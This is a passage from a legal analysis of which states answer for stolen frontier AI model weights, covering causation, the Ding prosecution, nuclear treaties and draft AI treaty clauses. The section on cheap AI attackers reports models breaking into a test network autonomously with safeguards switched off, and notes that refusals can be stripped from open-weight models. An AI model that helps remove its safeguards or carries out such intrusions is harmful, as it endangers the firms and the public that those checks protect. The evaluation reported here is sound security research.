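| Causation | State A can often say that the thieves would have succeeded anyway | State A can rarely say this |
| Who else can pay | State B, if it broke a rule and a court can hear the claim | The thieves, up to what they own, and perhaps the state they operated from |

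A successful criminal theft is some evidence of poor security. If a gang without state backing can steal the weights, the firm probably fell short of level three on RAND's scale. But State C has to prove that State A failed, not just that the firm did. A government that set strict rules, inspected the firm twice a year and received forged security records may have done everything due diligence required.

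The difference in causation is easiest to see with invented figures. Suppose a gang has a 20 per cent chance of stealing the weights with the firm's actual security, but only a 2 per cent chance with the security that a diligent State A would have required. The formula used earlier for the spies gives the share of thefts that the failure accounts for:

(0.20 − 0.02) / 0.20 = 0.90, or 90 per cent.

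If 100 gangs each made one attempt, 20 would succeed against the weak security and two against the better security. Better security would therefore prevent 90 per cent of the successful thefts, so State C can show that diligence would more likely than not have prevented this one. If the hospital attacks cost 90 million euros, State C could recover the full amount under the but-for test, provided it could also prove the later steps. Under the lost-chance approach it would get 81 million. In the earlier spy example, the failure of diligence accounted for only 25 per cent of thefts, and State C got nothing under the but-for test.

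State A owes more when a less dangerous thief succeeds, which may seem odd, because the test measures how much difference State A's failure made, not how dangerous the thief was. Similarly, a broken lock makes a big difference when the burglar is a teenager, but very little when he has explosives and could probably get in anyway.

### Criminals at home and abroad

State A is most exposed if the gang operates from State A's territory. In *Beyond State-Centrism*, Schmitt and Watts (2016) consider it uncontested that a state can make laws for private hackers on its territory, enforce those laws and try offenders. State A can tap the gang's phones, raid its premises and seize its computers, none of which it could do to an intelligence service working from State B.

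These powers also let State A do more after the theft. State A can't reach the file once spies working from State B have copied it, but a gang in State A might keep it on a drive there for a month while looking for a buyer. If the police know where the drive is and wait, State C has a second complaint, besides the one about the firm's security. State C would have to show that a prompt raid would probably have recovered every copy, or at least the copy that reached the attackers.

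If the attackers also run the model from State A, State C can apply the Corfu Channel rule to the attack itself. The theft may then matter mainly as evidence, because a government that knew which gang had the model would have had good reason to watch that gang.

Suppose the gang operates from State E. State A can still extend its criminal law to the gang, because a state may legislate against cyber operations that harm its companies even if the hackers are foreigners abroad. As Schmitt and Watts explain, however, it can enforce that law only if the hackers come to its territory or State E agrees to let it act there. State A can indict the gang and wait for its members to travel to a country that will extradite them. As with foreign spies, State A's lack of power over the gang does not excuse the unlocked server.

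State E, unlike State A, can make the arrests. If it accepts a binding due diligence duty and does nothing after State A sends it the gang members' names and server addresses, its inaction becomes hard to defend.

It is less clear that State E's duty covers the theft, because lawyers often test this by asking whether the private operation would have been unlawful if a state had carried it out. Schmitt and Watts think that a state violates sovereignty if it alters or destroys data on a foreign company's systems, but they consider the law on merely extracting data uncertain. State E can therefore rely on the doubt about whether espionage is lawful, just as State B can. If copying the weights would not have been wrongful for a state, State E can say that it had no duty to stop a gang from copying them.

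State E could not say this about an attack on State C's hospitals, because closing wards and disabling medical systems go far beyond copying data. So if the attackers worked from State E with its knowledge, State C would probably have a better claim against State E than against State A.

### Insiders, tolerated hackers and buyers

A theft may involve both criminals and a government. For example, State B's service might pay one of the firm's engineers to copy the weights. If it tells him what to take, the theft is State B's act under article 8, but on causation the case is closer to an ordinary crime. State B's skilled hackers matter little because the engineer already has access. The same precautions that stop an employee who steals for himself, such as requiring a second person's approval for large transfers, would have stopped him. State A can also arrest him.

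Whether a theft is State B's act can depend on when State B recruited the engineer. If the engineer copied one model in March to start his own company, and State B found out and paid him to copy the next model in June, only the June theft is State B's act. State C would need to know which model the attackers used.

Some governments might tolerate a gang of hackers as long as it robs only foreigners. Tolerance does not satisfy article 8, so the government is responsible at most for failing to stop the thefts. Its position changes if it gives the gang a list of AI firms to rob. A speech urging patriots to seize foreign technology is probably not enough, since Khomeini's general appeal to the students was not. For State A, a tolerated gang is as hard to arrest as a foreign spy but may be no more skilled than any other gang, so State A has only a weak argument on causation.

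A government might also buy the weights from criminals after the theft. If it had ordered the weights beforehand, article 8 of the ILC Articles would probably apply. If not, State C might rely on article 11, under which private conduct becomes a state's act if and to the extent that the state acknowledges and adopts it as its own. The second stage of the Tehran case is the model for this rule.

Article 11 is hard to apply to a secret purchase, because the buyer acknowledges nothing and paying for a file is not the same as adopting the break-in. The comparison with Tehran also has limits, because Iran prolonged an ongoing wrong, whereas the thieves finished copying the weights before the government became involved. Adoption would be easier to show if the government announced that the gang had acted for the nation and that it would keep the model until State A lifted its sanctions. A government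 can avoid this by keeping quiet, so article 11 is unlikely to apply to a careful buyer.

A state that buys stolen weights is still responsible for what its organs do with them. Schmitt and Watts argue that a state violates the ban on intervention if it gives insurgents malware and trains them to use it against another state. If State B bought the stolen model, gave it to insurgents fighting State C's government, and trained them to use it, State C could probably complain of intervention without proving who stole the model.

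Even if a government clearly adopted the theft as its own, the causal claim against State A would not change. The thieves had a criminal gang's skills when they broke in, and a government's later approval does not make them harder to stop. Better security would still have prevented 90 per cent of such thefts. The adoption would, however, give State C another state to pursue.

### The Ding case

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows how hard it can be to connect an insider to a government. Ding joined Google in 2019 and began taking files three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was courting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He took thousands of pages about the hardware and software Google uses to train large models. In January 2026, a jury convicted him on seven counts of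 economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts against Ding, a former Google engineer, and let the seven theft counts stand. American law treats the theft of a trade secret as economic espionage if the thief intended or knew that it would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors had not proved such intent or knowledge beyond reasonable doubt. The judge found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that Ding meant to give the secrets to an official. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's conclusion that Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

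Attribution in international law would require more than the American offence does. Chhabria ruled earlier in the case that the offence does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported. Article 8 does require the government's involvement in the theft. An engineer who steals files hoping to sell something to a government later might commit economic espionage if he knew the theft would benefit that government, but the government would not be responsible for his theft. The ruling does not bind an international court, which would apply its own standard of proof and might see other evidence. But the trial produced no basis for treating Ding's theft as China's act.

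His punishment also illustrates how little a private thief may be able to pay. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). That sum would cover well under one per cent of the 90 million euros in the hospital example.

The United States could respond to the theft without attributing it to China. In October it sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding was by then appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

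### Cheap AI attackers

Much of the comparison assumes that criminals are less capable than spies. Schmitt and Watts already doubted this in 2016, writing that private hackers could sometimes match or surpass states. AI is now making advanced hacking much cheaper.

On 1 December 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute published the results of its hardest simulated attack on a company network, which had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run. An older model failed every time. The newer of the two successful models needed a median of 15 hours and $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

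The AI Security Institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A criminal who rents such a model from its developer should face those safeguards, but one who runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can remove them. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the institute put open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten months. The institute warned that this lag did not predict how soon open models would match the most recent jumps. A gang that stole a frontier model would not have to wait for open models to catch up, and could use it to steal from other firms.

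The legal effect of AI depends on whether it helps criminals mainly against weak security or against diligent security too, so State A cannot assume that it will soon be able to treat every gang as unstoppable. Suppose AI triples the gang's chance of success against weak security, from 20 to 60 per cent, while diligent security still limits it to 2 per cent. State A's failure would then account for 97 per cent of thefts instead of 90. If AI also raised the chance against diligent security to 45 per cent, the figure would fall to 25 per cent, the same as for the spies.

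Recent attacks in Britain fit the first possibility better. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre, the country's cybersecurity agency, has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The institute's test supports the second possibility, since its network followed many good security practices and was still compromised.

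The low cost of attempts could matter even without greater skill. A gang with a 2 per cent chance per attempt would have an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, which would cost less than $17,000 at $168 each. It would almost certainly succeed against the weak security, so State A's failure would account for only about 13 per cent of thefts. As with the spies, however, real attempts are not independent, and State C could fairly argue that security which lets the same gang try 100 times is not diligent.

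Easy attacks also make it harder for State A to deny a breach. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports a November speech in which the head of the British agency warned that attackers can now exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale, though he added that AI also helps defenders find and fix weaknesses faster. A government that has heard such warnings can hardly call an AI-assisted break-in unforeseeable, and it can require firms to test their networks with the same tools.

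Spies still have some advantages that software does not provide, such as agents who will spend years in a job, officers with diplomatic cover and a government that will protect them if they are caught. Criminals can bribe or threaten an engineer, but they will usually find it harder to plant one. The distinction between spies and criminals should therefore last longer for thefts that need people inside the building than for thefts over a network.

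Meanwhile, network thieves will become harder to identify. Investigators could once treat a very skilful break-in as a sign of government involvement, but cheap AI tools make that inference less safe. Suppose there was only one attempt, equally likely to have been made by spies or a gang, with the single-attempt chances of success from the two original examples. For every 80 thefts under weak security, there would be 47 under diligent security, so the lack of diligence would account for 41 per cent of thefts. Under the but-for test, State C would win if it could prove that the gang did it, but would lose if the thief remained unknown. State A would therefore have a reason to blame a foreign service, and a court should ask it to produce the firm's access logs before believing it.

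## How could a treaty deal with theft by another state?

A treaty could give a host state the same obligations whoever steals the weights. State A would then have no legal reason to blame a foreign service, because its only such reason is that the thief's identity can change what it owes. A treaty could also settle whether State A must guard weights for other countries' benefit at all, and which countries may complain if it does not. State C's claim is weakest on these two points.

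Article 55 of the ILC Articles lets special rules displace the general ones, so the parties to a treaty would be fairly free to set their own rules on causation, proof and compensation. They could also give a court jurisdiction over every party in advance, so that State C would not have to seek consent after the attack. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, so State B would owe nothing under the treaty if it stayed out. If State C stayed out, it could rely on the treaty only if the parties meant to give outsiders that right.

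### How nuclear treaties treat theft

Governments have already had to decide who is responsible for dangerous material that could be stolen. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, opened for signature in 1980, mainly set rules for protecting nuclear material in international transport. An amendment adopted in 2005 and in force since 2016 extended those rules to material and facilities in peaceful use inside each country.

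Article 2A of the amended convention requires each party to maintain an appropriate regime to protect nuclear material against theft. The party must have laws and a regulator, and must apply a list of principles as far as reasonable and practicable. One principle is that protection should reflect the state's own current evaluation of the threat. Article 2A imposes a duty of effort, like due diligence. After a theft, article 5 requires the party to take steps to inform, as soon as possible, the other states that seem to be concerned. The convention has no rule on compensation.

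The duty to protect the material does not depend on who might steal it. The amendment excludes the activities of a state's military forces on official duty, to the extent that other rules of international law govern them. If State B sent a military unit to steal plutonium, the unit's conduct could therefore fall outside the convention. On an ordinary reading, State A would still have to guard against the theft, because the exclusion applies to the unit's conduct and not to State A's duty. The exclusion probably would not cover a civilian intelligence service.

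Separate conventions on civil liability govern compensation. Under them, victims sue the company operating a nuclear plant, not its government. The main worldwide one, the Vienna Convention of 1963, makes the operator liable without fault, even for material stolen from its plant. If the stolen material causes an accident abroad, victims can usually sue in the country where the accident happened, if that country has joined the convention. The operator must carry insurance, and its own state must cover any shortfall up to the limit of liability.

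Under the 1963 text, victims normally have ten years from the accident to sue, but if the material was stolen, they cannot sue more than twenty years after the theft. If someone stole plutonium in 2030 and it caused an accident in 2045, victims would have until 2050, not 2055. In the states that have joined it, a 1997 protocol gives victims thirty years from the accident to sue for deaths and injuries.

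An operator is not liable for damage directly due to "armed conflict, hostilities, civil war or insurrection", and under the 1997 protocol the operator has to prove that this was the cause. Peacetime espionage is none of these, so an operator remains liable after a theft by a foreign service, just as it would after a theft by a gang. It can recover what it paid from an individual who intended to cause nuclear damage, but a spy who only wanted the material for his government's laboratory had no such intention. The convention does not affect states' rights against each other under general international law, so the injured state could still pursue the spy's government.

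Neither set of treaties has a special rule for theft by another state. Their exceptions concern soldiers and wars. Both show that governments will accept some responsibility for what thieves might do with dangerous material, which supports the case for a similar rule for AI.

The comparison is weaker on compensation. Investigators can often trace nuclear material to its source, and a plutonium accident requires plutonium, but hackers without the stolen model may be able to use a free one. Tran lists strict liability and pooled compensation funds among the designs that AI law might borrow from fields such as nuclear energy. But Tran considers it unresolved whether governments should use public money to underwrite a private technology that does not clearly produce a public good.

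### What the draft AI agreements contain

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, is of little use to State C. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the convention's exemptions for national security and most private-sector activity to limit its effect, and an intelligence service's theft from a private firm involves both.

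Researchers outside government have drafted stricter agreements. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superhuman AI is likely to kill everyone if companies build it with current methods. As founding members, the United States and China would ban the largest training runs and put all but the smallest clusters of AI chips under monitoring.

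The draft's fifteen articles impose no duty to secure model weights, set no rule on their theft by a party, a state outside the agreement or criminals, and do not provide for compensation. Article XIII comes closest to banning theft by a party. Under that article, parties do not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner grants it. But the article is about official safety testing, so the drafters probably did not mean it to cover espionage.

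Other provisions protect secrets during inspections. Inspectors may not carry storage devices out of a training facility, and the agreement's technical body must keep its own information secure. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that this body would coordinate security standards at monitored facilities. An appendix recommends that governments better secure AI projects against terrorists and rogue states, but as a step they could take now, outside the agreement.

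A thief could also use a stolen model without breaking the draft's main limits, which apply to training and let parties train without oversight below 10^22 operations. Running the model involves no training, and removing its refusals usually takes far fewer operations than that. If State B used the stolen weights to develop superintelligence, other parties could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or force, but they would not have those powers if it used the model to attack hospitals.

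One article might even give State B an excuse for theft. The draft lets parties check on each other by "national technical means", the arms-control term for a state's own intelligence gathering, and defines this to include cyber capabilities. Parties promise not to interfere with these checks or deliberately conceal things from them. State B could say that it entered the firm's network to look for forbidden training. This would be a poor defence, because the checks must be consistent with international law and finding out whether a company is training a model doesn't require keeping a copy of it. But the promise also creates a problem for State A, because security against theft can also block verification. A weight-security clause would have to specify that ordinary security is not concealment.

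The draft understandably does not address theft, since its purpose is to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Other proposals also focus on computing power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, which would restrict exports of the best chips to states that do not comply with an international agency's safeguards. Those restrictions might leave State B with too few chips to run a stolen model widely, but the agreement would not determine who pays if State B used the model anyway.

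Any theft clause would also need somebody to decide whether a party had broken it. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040. A critical post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the deal has no actual decision procedures. MIRI's draft has a decision procedure, but its council initially consists of the United States and China and acts only by consensus, so a member that had stolen weights could block a finding against itself. A related text from If Anyone Builds It, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, instead has a council of 15 that decides most matters by majority, though its drafters write that they are "not well-versed in international law".

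European law comes closer to a weight-security clause than these drafts do. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to protect their most capable general-purpose models against unauthorised access, release and theft. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the accompanying Code of Practice makes this a continuing duty that depends on foreseeable threats. Companies are expected to control access, guard against insiders and have outsiders test their defences. The duty falls on companies, not governments, but negotiators could use much of its content in a treaty.

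### Four clauses compared

Suppose that States A, B and C all join a treaty on AI weights. It makes a state that takes weights liable for harm done with its copy, including any copy that leaks from it, whether or not the espionage was lawful. State C can therefore claim its 90 million euros from State B if it can prove the theft. The remaining choice is what State A owes, and four clauses would give quite different answers:

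- Under a guarantee, State A promises that no frontier weights will leave its firms without permission, and pays for the harm if they do.
- Under a duty of effort, State A must take reasonable steps, and pays only for harm that its failure caused.
- Under a safe harbour, State A pays nothing if the firm met an agreed security standard and State A gave prompt warning. Otherwise it pays in full, even if the thieves might have succeeded anyway.
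- Under an exemption, State A pays nothing if the thief was a state, and has a duty of effort against everyone else.

The invented figures from earlier show how each clause affects State A's reasons to invest in security. State B's operation has a 60 per cent chance of success against a careless State A and a 45 per cent chance against a diligent one. A theft has a one-in-eight chance of leading to the hospital attacks, so each theft causes 11.25 million euros of harm on average. Diligence prevents 15 thefts in every 100 operations, which avoids about 1.7 million euros of harm per operation. The table gives the average amount State A would pay per operation, assuming that it always warns promptly.

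| Clause | Careless State A | Diligent State A | Saved by diligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | €6.75m | €5.06m | €1.69m |
| Duty of effort, but-for test | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Duty of effort, award for the lost chance | €1.69m | Nothing | €1.69m |
| Safe harbour | €6.75m | Nothing | €6.75m |
| Exemption for theft by states | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

A guarantee protects State C best, because State C need not prove that anyone was careless. State A pays State C the whole 90 million and then tries to recover the money from State B. Diligence saves State A an amount equal to the harm it prevents, so State A has a financial reason to buy security whenever it is worth the cost. State A has no reason to invent a foreign thief to avoid paying State C, though it still has an incentive to find a solvent government from which to recover the money.

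The guarantee would discourage disclosure much more, because State A would have to pay even if it had done everything right, and its lawyers would advise silence after every theft. Host states would also probably refuse to sign. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls protecting weights against the most capable adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security. A government that gave the guarantee today would be accepting liability for thefts by foreign spies that it may be unable to prevent, so the treaty should specify whether it could plead force majeure.

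Governments would find a duty of effort easier to accept, because they have already accepted one for nuclear material. However, the but-for test would often leave State C with only its claim against State B. The drafters could avoid this by awarding compensation for the lost chance, which gives State A the same incentive as a guarantee at a quarter of the cost to a careless state.

A diligent government could safely announce a theft, but a careless one would still have reasons to hide it or blame it on a foreign service. Investigators would therefore have to argue about the thief's skill in every case.

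**Safe harbour.** If State A met the standard and gave its warning in time, only State B is liable. If State A missed the standard or warned too late, State C can claim the full 90 million from either state. State A therefore saves 6.75 million euros per operation by complying, which is four times what the extra security is worth in the example. A bad standard could make State A waste a lot of money, and under a good one it would have no financial reason to do more than the standard requires.

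A standard with a clear list of requirements would help firms that lack experience. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony* (2026), Lohn described American AI companies as often "relative upstarts" with little experience of sophisticated espionage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had committed to protecting their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public security commitments.

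Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for the highest level of security is an obvious starting point, but China might object to it as American because it draws on documents from the NSA and other US security bodies. Companies cannot yet meet the standard in full, so the parties could begin with a lower level of security and raise it on fixed dates.

Checking compliance is difficult because an inspector from a rival state would learn how the defences work. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that hardware could enforce limits on who holds a set of weights, which would help countries make verifiable commitments to each other. Until such hardware exists, inspectors from neutral countries would be safer than inspectors from State B.

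The warning requirement needs its own incentive, because a State A that has already failed the security standard gains nothing by warning others. The treaty could halve its liability if it gave a warning. A careless State A that did so would then owe 45 million euros, or about 3.4 million per operation on average, which is still twice the value of the extra security. State C would recover less from State A, but its hospitals would have had time to prepare. The time limit for warning should run from when a firm with proper monitoring would have noticed the theft, since running it from actual discovery would encourage firms not to look.

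Under a safe harbour, State A owes the same whoever the thief is, so it has little reason to lie about the thief's identity. State C bears the main loss when State A has complied and State B denies involvement. A fund financed by all countries with frontier AI firms could cover that loss and then seek repayment from State B.

**Exemption.** The best argument for exempting theft by states is that a government cannot control another government's spies. A state thief may also be less dangerous than a gang, because it has reason to keep its copy to itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly notes that states which had extracted AI research secrets could secure them against further spread. But the case of State B's contractor shows that states do not always keep what they steal secure.

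Only State B is liable under the exemption, and if it does not pay, State C bears the loss. State A still has a reason to keep criminals out, but none to pay for the extra security needed to stop spies. But the exemption encourages State A to announce a theft if it can blame another state. With 90 million euros at stake, State A would be tempted to blame one on weak evidence.

The treaty could require State A to prove that another state was responsible for the theft, just as a nuclear operator must prove that armed conflict caused the damage. But a secret break-in is harder to prove than a war. Even if State A's claim were true, it might have to choose between paying and revealing how it watches State B's intelligence service.

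The safe harbour looks like the best of the four options, at least if a fund backs it. Host states have a reason to sign because they can keep the promise, and once they have signed, they are better off giving a prompt warning than staying silent. But governments are more likely to agree to the duty of effort, because they can accept the word "reasonable" without agreeing on what it requires.

### When the thief brings the complaint

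If a treaty makes State A answerable for poor security, State B could exploit it by stealing the weights, denying the theft, and then accusing State A of failing to protect them. State B might have quite good evidence, since its hackers would have seen the defences from the inside.

State B might do this to get a ruling that embarrasses State A, or to trigger the measures that a treaty allows against a violator. Under MIRI's draft, those measures include extra monitoring, sanctions and making the violator give up AI hardware. State B might also call State A's failure a material breach and use it as a ground for leaving the treaty. It would not be seeking compensation, because it has gained a model and lost nothing, and its own part in the theft would count against any claim.

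International law has a principle against profiting from one's own wrong. In 1927, at an earlier stage of the Chorzów Factory case, the court held that a state cannot rely on another's failure to meet an obligation if its own illegal act prevented the other from meeting it. The principle fits very well where State A has guaranteed that no weights would leave and State B's theft is the reason they did.

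If the treaty imposes a duty of effort, State A can't easily use State B's theft as a defence, because State B's hackers did not prevent State A from inspecting the firm. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in 2019, in a case that also involved alleged espionage. Pakistan had arrested an Indian citizen, Kulbhushan Jadhav, as a spy and refused to let Indian consular officials see him. It argued that India's own wrongdoing should defeat India's claim. The Court disagreed, partly because Pakistan had not explained how anything India had done prevented it from granting access. On this reasoning, State B could steal the weights and still be right that State A had neglected its duty.

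The principle also requires an illegal act. If the treaty makes State B pay for harm but does not forbid the theft, State B can argue that it did nothing illegal. The parties should therefore either ban the theft of weights or expressly bar claims by any state that took or knowingly received them. The bar should apply only to that state, so that State C keeps its claim.

State B would have more trouble using the breach to get out of the treaty. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary later abandoned its part, Czechoslovakia prepared to divert the river on its own, and Hungary declared the treaty at an end. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that Hungary's own conduct had prejudiced its right to terminate the treaty.

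State B could instead withdraw openly. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice, while Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months for an agreement that limits computing power. Either period could end before a stolen model did any damage. Under the general law of treaties, withdrawal does not cancel obligations that have already arisen, but State B might argue that its obligation arose only when the hospitals closed. The treaty should therefore tie liability to the date of the theft, just as the 1963 nuclear convention counts its outer time limit from that date, so that a state that withdraws afterwards is still liable.

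These rules work only if someone can establish that State B was the thief. When State B first complains, State A may only suspect it. If the treaty let State A dismiss the complaint on suspicion alone, any careless host could do the same to its critics. A neutral inspector could examine the firm's security before anyone knows who broke in. If the complaint is accurate, State A should have to fix the defects, even if State B is later found to be the thief and gets nothing from its claim.
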